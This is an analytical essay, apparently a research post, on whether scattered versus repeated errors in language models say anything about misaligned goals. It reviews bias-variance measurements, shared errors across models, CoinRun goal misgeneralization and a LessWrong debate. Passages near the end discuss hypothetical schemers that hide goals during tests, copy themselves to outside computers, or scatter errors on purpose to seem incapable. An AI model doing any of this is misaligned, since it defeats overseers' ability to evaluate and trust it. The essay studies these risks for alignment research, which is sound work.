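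Some of these contradictions concern goals directly. When asked whether it had motivations its developers did not intend, the insecure-code model claimed in one run to want power for itself and in another to want a better world at any cost. Other researchers had reported that a different model, trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, takes on his persona. Graham and colleagues found that this model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Taken together, its Hitler-like answers do not describe a stable character, although a count of them would suggest one.

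Lost ability might explain part of the difference. GPT-4.1 solves 94% of a standard set of school maths problems, while the insecure-code model solves 78% and the model that exploits scoring solves 74%. These last two were also the least consistent. But most of the other fine-tuned models lost no accuracy in maths and still contradicted themselves more than the frontier models did. Adding written-out reasoning to the training examples reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored two politically slanted models to normal, though the team ran only a few such trials.

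A smaller experiment separated random scatter from the effect of framing. The team asked 20 factual questions in three ways each, for instance neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. They collected 20 answers to each version and gave the judge all 60 without revealing the framing. If *G* is the group an answer falls into and *V* is the framing, the total spread divides into two parts:

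$$H(G)=I(G;V)+H(G\mid V)$$

The first part is the variation due to framing, and the second is the variation that remains when the framing is fixed. Suppose a model says "yes" all 20 times under each of two framings and "no" all 20 times under the third. Its total spread is 0.64 nats, all of it due to framing. If it instead said "yes" two thirds of the time under every framing, the total would be the same but none of it would be due to framing.

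Every frontier model took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, even with all three framings combined. The insecure-code model and the model that exploits scoring did not take a single position on any question. Wherever answers varied much, the variation within a single framing was several times larger than the variation due to framing. So these models were not simply responding to cues about what the user wanted.

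The judge seems reliable. When the team shuffled the answers and ran it again, it gave the same verdict 92% of the time on whether a set contained one position or several. A smaller model agreed with the judge equally often, and the judge made no mistakes on 87 artificial sets with known groupings. A fourth check, which grouped answers by the similarity of their text, split 95% of the sets that the judge had split. This is weaker evidence, because the check found about six groups per set on average, compared with the judge's 1.5, so it would have split most sets anyway.

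Graham and colleagues do not claim that the frontier models are coherent. They chose the questions and had no independent test of whether each one was ambiguous or left a model indifferent. They also admit that their idea of an obvious answer largely matches what companies train chatbots to say, which could favor the frontier models. And 20 runs can miss rare behavior, since an answer that a model gives 1% of the time has only about an 18% chance of appearing in them.

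The experiment also lacked a comparison set of ambiguous questions scored in the same way, so the low scores could mean either that clear questions remove most of the variation or that these questions were easy. Scherrer and colleagues, whom Graham and colleagues cite, found models mostly consistent in unambiguous moral scenarios, which gives some support to the first explanation. Neither result is strong evidence about long tasks. In this experiment, the team switched reasoning off or set it to low for every model that had it, while Hägele and colleagues found the largest variance share where models reasoned longest.

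### Questions with one right answer

The natural reply is that none of this gives a model a reason to vary its answers to a science question. No opponent is trying to predict the answer to a GPQA question, and the run ends before the model could use any information gained by guessing. Only one option earns the mark, so a model scores best by always giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. It can be indifferent between two options only if it assigns them about the same probability, and then the problem is a lack of knowledge.

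This reply is largely correct, except about variation left over from training. A penalty for moving away from a reference model applies to science questions too, and would preserve variation wherever the reference model's own answers varied. Ambiguity may matter for a few badly written questions. But imprecise reasoning is a better explanation for most of the variation on GPQA than exploration, indifference or ambiguity.

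The other explanations are more plausible for SWE-Bench. Two different fixes that both pass every check add nothing to the error. But a report of a real software problem may not specify what the fix should do, and an agent that interprets the report differently from run to run will fail some of those runs. Agents also experiment as they work, and an early experiment can change the run's outcome.

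These explanations best fit the multiple-choice safety questions, which ask what a model would accept or prefer. On the question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between A and B on almost every run, but it had to name a letter even if it had no preference or thought the answer depended on details the question left out. Hägele and colleagues let models reply freely in a second version, but measuring how much free replies vary does not show whether they contradict one another. When Graham and colleagues asked clear questions and accepted any answer, including "it depends", Sonnet 4 was among the sixteen models that rarely contradicted themselves. Those questions were different, so this result doesn't settle why Sonnet 4 switched, but it makes the switching only weak evidence that the model has no stable view about being disconnected.

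## Systematic error without a misaligned goal

A system that is trying to give the right answer will still give the same wrong answer on every run if it is sure of something false. Consistent errors can therefore occur without a misaligned goal, although the argument's fourth premise holds that they look like the work of one.

### Confident and wrong

Suppose an assistant that arranges calls between London and Tokyo believes that Tokyo is always eight hours ahead. That is true in summer, but in winter the difference is nine hours. In January, a user asks what time it will be in London when it is 5 p.m. in Tokyo. The assistant answers 9 a.m. in every run, but the right answer is 8 a.m. Its error is entirely bias, even though its goal is to give the right time and it would do so if someone corrected its belief.

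*Miscalibration* is a mismatch between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose a system answers 100 two-option questions and is 90% confident in each answer. If it is well calibrated, about 90 of the answers are correct. If only 60 are correct, the system is overconfident.

Overconfidence can turn scattered errors into repeated ones. The agent that imagines a single case and gives the answer that is correct in that case had an error-incoherence of 0.83 when it favored the right option on 60% of questions and was 60% confident each time. If its confidence rises to 90% and it still favors the same options, it departs from its usual answer in 10% of runs. It then misses the target in 10% of runs on the 60% of questions where it favors the right option, and in 90% of runs on the other 40%, which is 42% overall. Error-incoherence falls to 0.10/0.42, or 0.24. (By squared distance,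 it falls from 0.50 to 0.21.) The agent's goal has not changed, and its accuracy has risen from 52% to 58%.

Language models can be overconfident in a similar way. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 students in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question. In 77% of cases on GPQA, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model in the family was less consistent and slightly more accurate. On 28% of the questions, the largest model was confidently wrong for every student who tested it, even though the students had written their own prompts.

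Some of this repetition had little to do with beliefs about science. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, the largest model's usual answer kept the same content on only 56% of them. The model also chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of the option's content. Avoiding one letter produces bias, but few people would call it a goal.

### Beliefs, abilities and goals

The scheduling assistant could make its mistake for other reasons. It might be unable to handle seasonal clock changes, however clearly the user explains them, and so apply the same time difference all year. Or it might have acquired the goal of sparing the London staff early calls, and say 9 a.m. even though it knows the call is at 8. A false belief, a missing ability and a different goal would each produce the same wrong answer in all thirty runs, and so an error-incoherence of 0.

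RobertM raised part of this problem in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias in propensity, and that only bias in propensity bears on misalignment. Ability means what a system can do when it tries, and propensity means what it tends to do.

The objection was aimed at the paper's toy experiment. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves downhill, step by step, on a bowl-shaped function

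$$f(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\mathsf T}A\,(x-b)$$

whose lowest point is at *b*. Each model then produced its own path, and the team measured how far it ended from *b*. Smaller models reached a stage where they could no longer follow the right path and stalled, which reduced their variance. RobertM thought it clear that these models were not misaligned in the propensity sense.

A model that had learned the wrong objective would head for the same wrong point from every start, whereas a model that lacked the ability to finish would stop in places that depended on where it began. But from any single starting point, both could end up equally far from *b* on every run, and so have the same bias.

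Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the objection confusing. He said a propensity is a tendency to behave in a particular way, which a lack of ability could cause, and asked whether RobertM meant "intention" instead. This is a fair reading of the word, since a calculator with a broken 7 key has a propensity to leave out sevens. But if any tendency counts as a propensity, bias shows only that a model tends to go wrong in a certain way. The fourth premise needs a narrower sense of propensity, in which the system could have done the right thing but tended to do something else.

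David Johnston thought RobertM had overlooked the experiment's main result, which was that bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. Johnston took this as evidence that models learn the right target first, though he doubted that the test was a great one. His doubt seems justified, because bias would also fall if the small and large models had learned the same target and the large ones were just better at reaching it.

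### The paper's own division of bias

Hägele and colleagues write their own split of bias as a sum:

$$\text{Bias}=\text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the model's average departure from its training objective, and the second is that objective's departure from the intended one. ("Mesa" comes from "mesa-optimizer", a name for a trained model that itself pursues an objective.)

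Suppose developers want 100-word summaries, but their scoring system rates 120-word summaries highest. A model that averages 115 words has a Bias<sub>spec</sub> of 20 and a Bias<sub>mesa</sub> of −5, for a total bias of 15. A weaker model that averages 100 words because it cannot write longer summaries has a Bias<sub>spec</sub> of 20 and a Bias<sub>mesa</sub> of −20. Its total bias is 0 because its weakness happens to cancel the developers' mistake.

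Neither part isolates a goal. Bias<sub>spec</sub> compares two objectives, so in this example it is 20 for every model, including one the developers haven't trained yet. It can show that they are rewarding the wrong thing. A capable model may well come to aim at whatever they reward, but Bias<sub>spec</sub> doesn't show whether a particular model has done so. Bias<sub>mesa</sub> depends on the model, but it combines everything that pulls the model's average behavior away from the training objective, including false beliefs, missing abilities, and goals that nobody trained.

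If the paper's team was right that misspecification played little part in its tasks, nearly all the bias it measured was Bias<sub>mesa</sub>. If a model misremembers a fact about chemistry and repeats the mistake in thirty runs, the mistake counts towards Bias<sub>mesa</sub> just as a hidden aim would.

### When different models make the same mistake

Comparing models can help show why a model keeps making the same error. A misconception common in training text should cause the same error in models from several companies, whereas an unusual goal that one model happened to acquire should cause errors only in that model.

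In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and designs.

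Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models agree, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time by chance, so if they agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

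*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more similar mistakes on a test of Colombian law. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

These leaderboard comparisons don't show that each model would repeat its mistake if resampled. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of 46 GPQA questions wrong, and on 10 of those they usually gave the same wrong answer. The models' general habits would have produced about five such matches. GPT-4.1 gave its shared wrong answers in roughly 85% of runs, so it usually repeated these mistakes when resampled.

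The content of a shared mistake is often a clue to its cause. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a question about an accelerating object on which all four models answered 2,500 revolutions, while the answer in the key was 3,536. They had all set up the problem in the same way. On another question, they all gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key expressed the same energy per gram. A shared convention easily explains this choice of units, whereas it is hard to think of a goal that would lead four models to prefer moles to grams.

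Sometimes models appear to share a mistake because the answer key is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are exceptional, but they show that when nearly all models give the same answer and it differs from the target, the target may need checking.

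Correlated errors can also overstate how far models share misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

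Many repeated errors, however, are particular to one model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defined a self-consistent error as one where a model's default answer is wrong and fifteen random samples all mean the same thing. When one of Alibaba's models made such an error, a larger model from Meta consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This is compatible with the leaderboard results, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Meta's model may have known many of the answers here. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases introduced by training as possible causes, but leave the question open.

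They also found that self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of larger models' errors on these short factual questions. If such errors were a sign of a misaligned goal, larger models would seem more misaligned when answering these questions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked inside fifteen models. They trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true. If these readings wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> for two models, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

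$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both error rates were 20%, independent errors would coincide on 4% of false claims, and errors with a correlation of 0.3 would coincide on 8.8%. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. So the overlap is also present in the models' internal activity, although a classifier can give the wrong answer even when the model represents the truth correctly.

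Convergence does not rule out goals, because companies train their models in similar ways and several models could acquire the same unwanted aim, such as pleasing the user. This possibility is worth considering when the shared answers concern flattery or shutdown, but shared misconceptions are a much better explanation for errors about chemistry and Colombian law.

### One hundred failed agents

Exam questions are very different from the long tasks on which a misaligned agent could do the most harm. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents on 64 software and research tasks in which the user's instruction left out much of what the task required. In one, online payments keep timing out and the user asks for a module that retries each payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent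 that does what the user asked will charge customers twice.

The team examined 100 failed episodes from twelve models and assigned each a main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Replaced a documented rule with one of its own | 25 |
| Collapsed, for example by repeating identical commands | 24 |
| Left a violation unfixed after its own test run had displayed it | 21 |
| Fixed the reported problem but not the rule behind it | 11 |
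| Followed the user's mistaken belief against the records | 10 |
| Never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| Broke something that had worked | 4 |

Liu and colleagues classify 72 of these failures as mishandled evidence, which is all of them except the collapses and the cases where an agent broke something. An agent could submit its work up to four times and often kept the same fault throughout. If an agent charged customers twice, and did so again after a complaint, someone who saw only the results might suspect that it wanted the money.

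The comparison with full instructions makes that suspicion less plausible. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol met every requirement on 64% of tasks when the instructions stated them all, but on only 11% at the first attempt when they did not. This drop was between 53 and 67 percentage points for each of the eight strongest models. When one of these models failed to fix a reported fault in either of its next two submissions, it met the same requirement 84% of the time under full instructions. An agent that aimed to double-charge customers would be unlikely to stop because the instructions mentioned it, unless it was also hiding its aim. The models could usually do the work but had a poor understanding of what it required.

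The audit is limited as evidence about bias because it classified what agents did in single episodes. The errors were repeated within a run, and a fresh run might have failed differently. The largest group can also be read differently, because an agent that defends its own rule against the project's documents is following something, even if only a mistaken idea of what the user wants.

### The agent that ran past the coin

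Repeated error can come from a wrong goal. The best-known example is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The game's character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still crossed the levels skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

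The repetition alone does not make this a wrong goal, since RobertM's broken model that gives every question the same answer repeats its errors too. The CoinRun agent kept its skill, and one simple aim, moving right, predicted where it went in level after level. Langosco and colleagues build both features into their definition. An agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal if it earns little reward and its path τ satisfies, on average,

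$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where the left side is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some goal, and the right side is its probability if the system is a device following a fixed rule with no goal. They computed these probabilities only for a simple grid world, and relied on less formal evidence for CoinRun.

A false belief could also explain this behavior, but a goal of moving right is the simpler explanation. The paper's introduction mentions that such an agent might not recognize the coin in an unfamiliar place, and an agent that wanted the coin and expected it at the end of the level would also run right. But the game shows the coin on the screen, and the agent passes it. Further experiments favored moving right over another candidate goal, reaching the wall at the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced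 the problem, so this kind of agent could learn the intended goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply that term only when the system could have achieved the intended goal. Otherwise, they call it a capability failure. They illustrate the difference with one agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the partner took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected penalties that it could observe. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Either failure would show high bias if it happened on every run, but only following the bad partner looks like pursuing a goal.

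Johnston cited CoinRun as an example of a misaligned agent that errs consistently. The example supports the second premise, at least for a simple agent in a game it has mastered. It does not support the fourth premise, which makes the converse inference from consistent error to a misaligned goal.

### Goals that leave no mark on the measurements

A system can also have a misaligned goal without showing repeated errors during testing. RobertM raised this worry about deceptive schemers, and Sohl-Dickstein answered that they correspond to bias. Johnston likewise thought there were reasons to expect low variance from schemers, but none to expect it from systems that merely make mistakes.

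Their answer is right about the outcomes the schemer cares about, but error-incoherence depends on the outcomes researchers score. A hidden goal produces bias only on tasks where it changes the result. A schemer that wants to copy itself to an outside computer gains nothing by giving wrong answers about organic chemistry. It may prefer to answer well so people trust it with more access, and its remaining errors will then be ordinary mistakes.

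Suppose such a system passes each of 99 ordinary tasks in 90% of runs. Its error-incoherence on these tasks, measured by squared distance, is 0.90. On one further task it can copy itself, and it does so in every run. If researchers include this task and score the copying as a failure, the total error rises from 9.9 to 10.9 while the variance stays at 8.91, so error-incoherence falls only to 0.82. The failures still look variance-dominated, although the most important one occurs in every run of its task. Researchers would find it by looking at that task separately, but might miss it in the overall ratio.

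Tests would not reveal a misaligned goal at all if the system recognized them and behaved well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. This weakens any inference from good behavior under test, though it is not evidence that current models have hidden goals.

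A schemer could even produce scattered errors on purpose. If it wanted to seem incapable of some dangerous kind of work, it could answer four-option questions correctly in half its runs and choose among the wrong options at random in the rest. All these errors would serve its goal, but its error-incoherence would be close to 1 by the Kullback–Leibler version and 0.67 by squared distance.

Systems with the intended goal, a misaligned goal or no goal can therefore all produce either pattern of error:

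| Goal | Repeated errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | An assistant with a false belief about time zones gives the same wrong time in every run | An agent that wants the right answer stops after imagining one case |
| Misaligned | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end of the level | A saboteur plants a flaw in a randomly chosen file |
| None | A broken model gives the same letter for every question | A program picks a letter at random |

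## The case that variance still counts as evidence

Systems with the intended goal, a misaligned goal or no goal can all make scattered errors, but they may not do so equally often. If variance-dominated failure is rarer among systems with a misaligned goal than among other systems, observing it in a particular system should make people somewhat less worried that the system has a misaligned goal, even though it doesn't rule one out.

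### How far the odds should move

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. Let *S* be variance-dominated failure and *M* a stable misaligned goal. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{no }M\mid S)}{P(M\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid \text{no }M)}{P(S\mid M)}\times\frac{P(\text{no }M)}{P(M)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that variance dominates the failures of 30% of systems with a stable misaligned goal and 70% of systems without one. The ratio is then 0.7/0.3. Seeing variance-dominated failure should move someone from even odds to 7 to 3 against such a goal, which lowers its probability from 50% to 30%. A starting probability of 10% would fall to about 4.5%.

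These numbers apply only if the goal affects the answers. On a chemistry exam, a system with a secret goal of copying itself will probably try to answer correctly, like any other system. The probability that variance dominates its failures is then 0.7 whether or not it has that goal, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the exam doesn't change the odds that it has the goal.

A researcher may not know whether the goal would affect a given test. Let *h* be the chance that it would not, either because the task is irrelevant to the goal or because the system is hiding the goal. The ratio becomes 0.7/(0.7*h* + 0.3(1 − *h*)).

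| Chance that the goal leaves the answers unchanged (*h*) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a misaligned goal, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 49% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

It is tempting to add more tasks and multiply the ratios. Ten tasks with a ratio of 7/3 each would give odds of nearly 4,800 to 1. But multiplying is legitimate only if the results are independent once we know whether the system has the goal, and a system that hides its goal on one task will probably hide it on the next. If it hides the goal on all of them or none, the ratio after *n* tasks is

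$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)(3/7)^n}$$

which can never exceed 1/*h*. At *h* = 0.9, no number of tasks can bring the chance of a misaligned goal below about 47%.

The calculation also separates the weak and strong readings of the argument's third step. Suppose a system is equally likely to have the intended goal, a misaligned goal or no stable goal, and the probabilities that variance dominates its failures are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. After variance-dominated failures are observed, the probability of a misaligned goal drops from 33% to 18%, while the other two rise to 41% each. The evidence counts against a misaligned goal, but it doesn't favor having no stable goal over having the intended one. Defenders of the strong reading would need a reason to think that variance dominates failures less often in systems with the intended goal than in systems with no stable goal.

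Measuring these probabilities would be better than inventing them, and an obvious way is to see how often failures scatter in models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Graham and colleagues resampled such models and found that the models contradicted themselves far more than ordinary ones did. Scatter may therefore be a sign of misalignment, but the models did not seem to hold any one bad goal steadily. Graham and colleagues suggest that the original model's harmless habits were still active alongside the new malicious ones, and they warn that such models may be poor stand-ins for a coherently misaligned system. So nobody yet has a measured value to replace the 0.3.

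### A competent system with the wrong objective

David Johnston gave a reason to expect a ratio above 1 in the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He started from the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, which is central to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of AI risk. On this account, improving models at some point acquire what Johnston called a "capabilities engine", which is very good at achieving a wide variety of things, but training does much less to settle what the engine should achieve.

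Johnston argued that such a system would take the best route to its wrong objective, so it would do the same thing each time and err in a consistent direction, unless randomizing were at least as good. If capabilities do not generalize further than alignment, an advanced system in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to blunder than to pursue the wrong objective competently. Its blunders could be random or depend on unimportant details, and there is no reason to expect them to be consistent. Johnston therefore thought it fairly clear that a very capable model with high variance and low bias would be evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, though he did not know whether it would be good evidence.

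RobertM was not persuaded that this justified the paper's conclusions. They expected both bias and variance to fall as models improved, but had no confident view about which would fall faster. They thought either outcome left room for deceptive schemers that look friendly in tests. At most, RobertM might lower their estimate of the probability of a misaligned superintelligence that was *not* a schemer, which they already considered not very likely.

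Johnston answered that this was the wrong update. He argued that evidence that alignment scales better than capabilities should make misaligned superintelligence seem less likely in general, so RobertM should either accept that or explain why the evidence was irrelevant. He also complained that RobertM had stated his doubts without addressing the reasons for expecting schemers to have low variance.

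Johnston and RobertM disagree about the value of *h* in the likelihood ratio. Nearly all the misaligned systems RobertM worries about would hide their goals in tests, which puts *h* close to 1. Johnston's reasoning works well for misaligned systems that don't hide their goals, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. It should make us somewhat less inclined to believe a system is of that kind, but on the tests in the study it is only weak evidence against schemers.

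On the account Johnston was testing, the engine appears only once models have improved enough. If the models of summer 2025 had not reached that point, they would have made scattered errors whether or not the account is right about later systems. Johnston thought a well-calibrated summary would describe the results as "extremely weak evidence" for expecting confusion rather than scheming from far more advanced systems. A likelihood ratio of 1.1, for instance, would lower someone's probability of scheming from 50% to about 48%.

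### Training small models to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues ran the experiment that bears most directly on Johnston's argument. They trained small models to copy an optimizer, a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a function, to find out whether a model becomes a good optimizer before or after it learns the right objective.

The function was a four-dimensional bowl, curved fifty times as sharply in one direction as in another, so that it formed a long, narrow valley. The team wrote an optimizer that took steps of length 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent. They ran it for 4,096 steps from each of 20,000 random starting points, which produced about 80 million examples of a position and the step that followed it. They wrote the numbers digit by digit and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each step from the current position.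 The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters.

The team then ran each model from 4,096 starting positions for 2,048 steps, adding each predicted step to the current position. Every position in training had come from the true optimizer's path, but here the model had to continue from wherever its earlier steps had taken it, so its mistakes could accumulate.

Prediction error fell along a smooth power law as the models grew, and larger models stayed on the true path for longer. At every model size, the share of error due to variance rose with the number of steps. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, so variance made up most of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions coherently.

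In this experiment, though, "variance" means the spread of endpoints across different starting points. The models always chose the most likely next digit, so a model started twice from the same position would take the same path both times, and resampling would have shown no variance.

Measuring how a model's endpoints vary across starting points is arguably a better way to look for a wrong goal. Suppose the lowest point on a line is at 0, and two models each start once from −1 and once from 1. One model stalls just short of the lowest point, at −0.1 and 0.1. The other has learned the wrong target and ends at 0.1 both times. All their endpoints are equally far from 0, but the stalled model's error is entirely variance and the other model's is entirely bias. However, this result does not belong to the same trend as the exam results, which measure how answers to one question vary.

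The fixed step length also increases variance's share of the error. An optimizer that always moves 0.005 cannot come to rest at the minimum. On a line, it might go from 0.0073 to 0.0023, then alternate between −0.0027 and 0.0023 indefinitely. Where it ends depends on where it began, so if the starting points surround the minimum evenly, a perfect copy of the optimizer would have a tiny error made up almost entirely of variance. This matters only for models that get within about a step of the minimum, but the trend leads towards such models.

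Whether a copy of an optimizer has a goal depends on what we count as a goal. If a system has a goal whenever assuming that goal helps predict its behavior, then a well-trained copy has the goal of reaching the lowest point, at least in the region it learned about. But its only input is its current position, so if someone moved the bottom of the bowl, the model would keep heading for the old location. In that respect, it is more like a thermostat than a person looking for the bottom of a valley in fog. The analogy with language models is still reasonable, because they also start by learning to predict what others produced, in their case text.

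A greater weakness is that the training data offered only one objective to learn. The CoinRun agent went wrong because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always coincided in training, so it could learn either goal. Claims that capabilities generalize further than alignment are about cases like that one. In this experiment, every training example led to the same minimum, and the test used that minimum again. The experiment shows that small models can learn where a procedure is going before they can follow it accurately, but it could not show which goal a model would learn if its training data fit two.

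### How rare optimizers are

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect scattered failures. A language model is a *dynamical system*, meaning that its current state determines, perhaps with some randomness, its next state. They state that systems that optimize a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would have zero probability of being one.

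A simple case shows where this comes from. Suppose a point *x* moves according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-Mx$$

where *M* is a square table of numbers. The point follows the steepest descent of some function only if *M* is symmetric. In two dimensions, *M* has four entries, and two of them must be exactly equal. Two numbers drawn at random from a continuous range will practically never be equal, so these optimizers have measure zero.

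The result depends on demanding exact steepest descent. Suppose we require only that the point always gets closer to the origin. Its squared distance falls at a rate of 2*x*<sup>T</sup>*Mx*, so this quantity must be positive for every *x* other than 0. If we draw the entries of *M* independently from a standard normal distribution, half of the one-dimensional systems meet this condition, as do about 15% of the two-dimensional ones. The share keeps shrinking as we add dimensions. That supports the more modest claim in the blog post by Hägele and colleagues, that steady progress towards a goal often requires more and more constraints as the number of dimensions grows. But such systems are rare and do not have measure zero.

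RobertM called the measure-zero claim a vacuous attempt to define away the possibility of superintelligence, and posted a rebuttal written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. According to the rebuttal, systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Training pushes systems hard towards useful behavior, so developers do not pick them at random.

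Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the rebuttal and said this was the point, since almost any property people want in a dynamical system is rare and usually takes hard work to get. This concession makes the argument weak evidence about goals. Developers are working hard to build systems that complete long tasks, so the rarity of such systems does not make them unlikely. Systems that pursue the *intended* goal are also rarer than systems that pursue any goal at all, because the first group is a subset of the second. Counting alone would therefore suggest that an optimizer probably has the wrong objective.

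The remaining question is whether training produces optimization or agreement with the training objective first. RobertM cited an article giving reasons to think that optimization might come easily. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model trained until it makes no errors would have both perfectly, and that the article did not address which one falls short while the model is still imperfect. His reply is fair, but it means the case for variance as evidence has to rest on measurements.

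### Longer and shorter runs on the same question

The defenders rely most on the measured link between reasoning length and variance. One commenter under RobertM's post thought this link was trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes but nobody would expect a misaligned goal to have more effect on them, so variance's share of the error must rise. This is not quite right, because Hägele and colleagues found that bias also grew on the questions with longer reasoning, though more slowly. But if people would expect variance's share to rise whether or not models have misaligned goals, the rise has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

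The team controlled for question difficulty by splitting the thirty runs on each question at their median length into a shorter and a longer half. They measured length by the amount of reasoning on GPQA and by the number of actions on SWE-Bench. On both benchmarks, the longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in the two halves. Question difficulty cannot explain this difference, because both halves contain the same questions.

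The LessWrong critique of this comparison attributes the difference to the questions, because longer reasoning can make more options seem plausible. Suppose the right answer is C, and the fifteen shorter runs give C five times and B ten times. The fifteen longer runs also give C five times, but they give A four times, B three times and D three times. Accuracy is one third in both halves, but error-incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.55 by squared distance, and from 0.5 to about 1 by the Kullback–Leibler version.

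If that is the cause, the effect may vary with a model's ability, but it has no obvious connection to goals. The explanation fits SWE-Bench less well because its tasks don't offer options to choose from, although a longer run does give an agent more chances to try a different repair.

The split also compares runs that became long on their own. *U-Space* (2026) finds that reasoning length is a useful sign of uncertainty on average, but not sufficient for judging any single answer, because right and wrong answers overlap heavily in length. The longer half may therefore contain more runs in which the model was unsure, and that uncertainty could have caused both the length and the scatter.

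Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, using the same trained parameters. Althoubi collected eight answers per question in each mode and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. On GPQA, turning reasoning on raised this rate from 65% to 77% for the smaller model and from 61% to 74% for the larger one. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across five tests. It also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to questions that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the increase was not just due to the models finding different questions hard when reasoning.

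Reasoning made these models' mistakes more alike, but unusually long reasoning is associated with more varied mistakes. The results are compatible, since Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers. Althoubi also cites work by Ghosal and colleagues, who forced models to think past their natural stopping point and found that the answers became more varied and less accurate. Together these findings make it hard to maintain that more reasoning in itself makes models less coherent. They fit better with the idea that the variation comes from runs that go on too long or get stuck.

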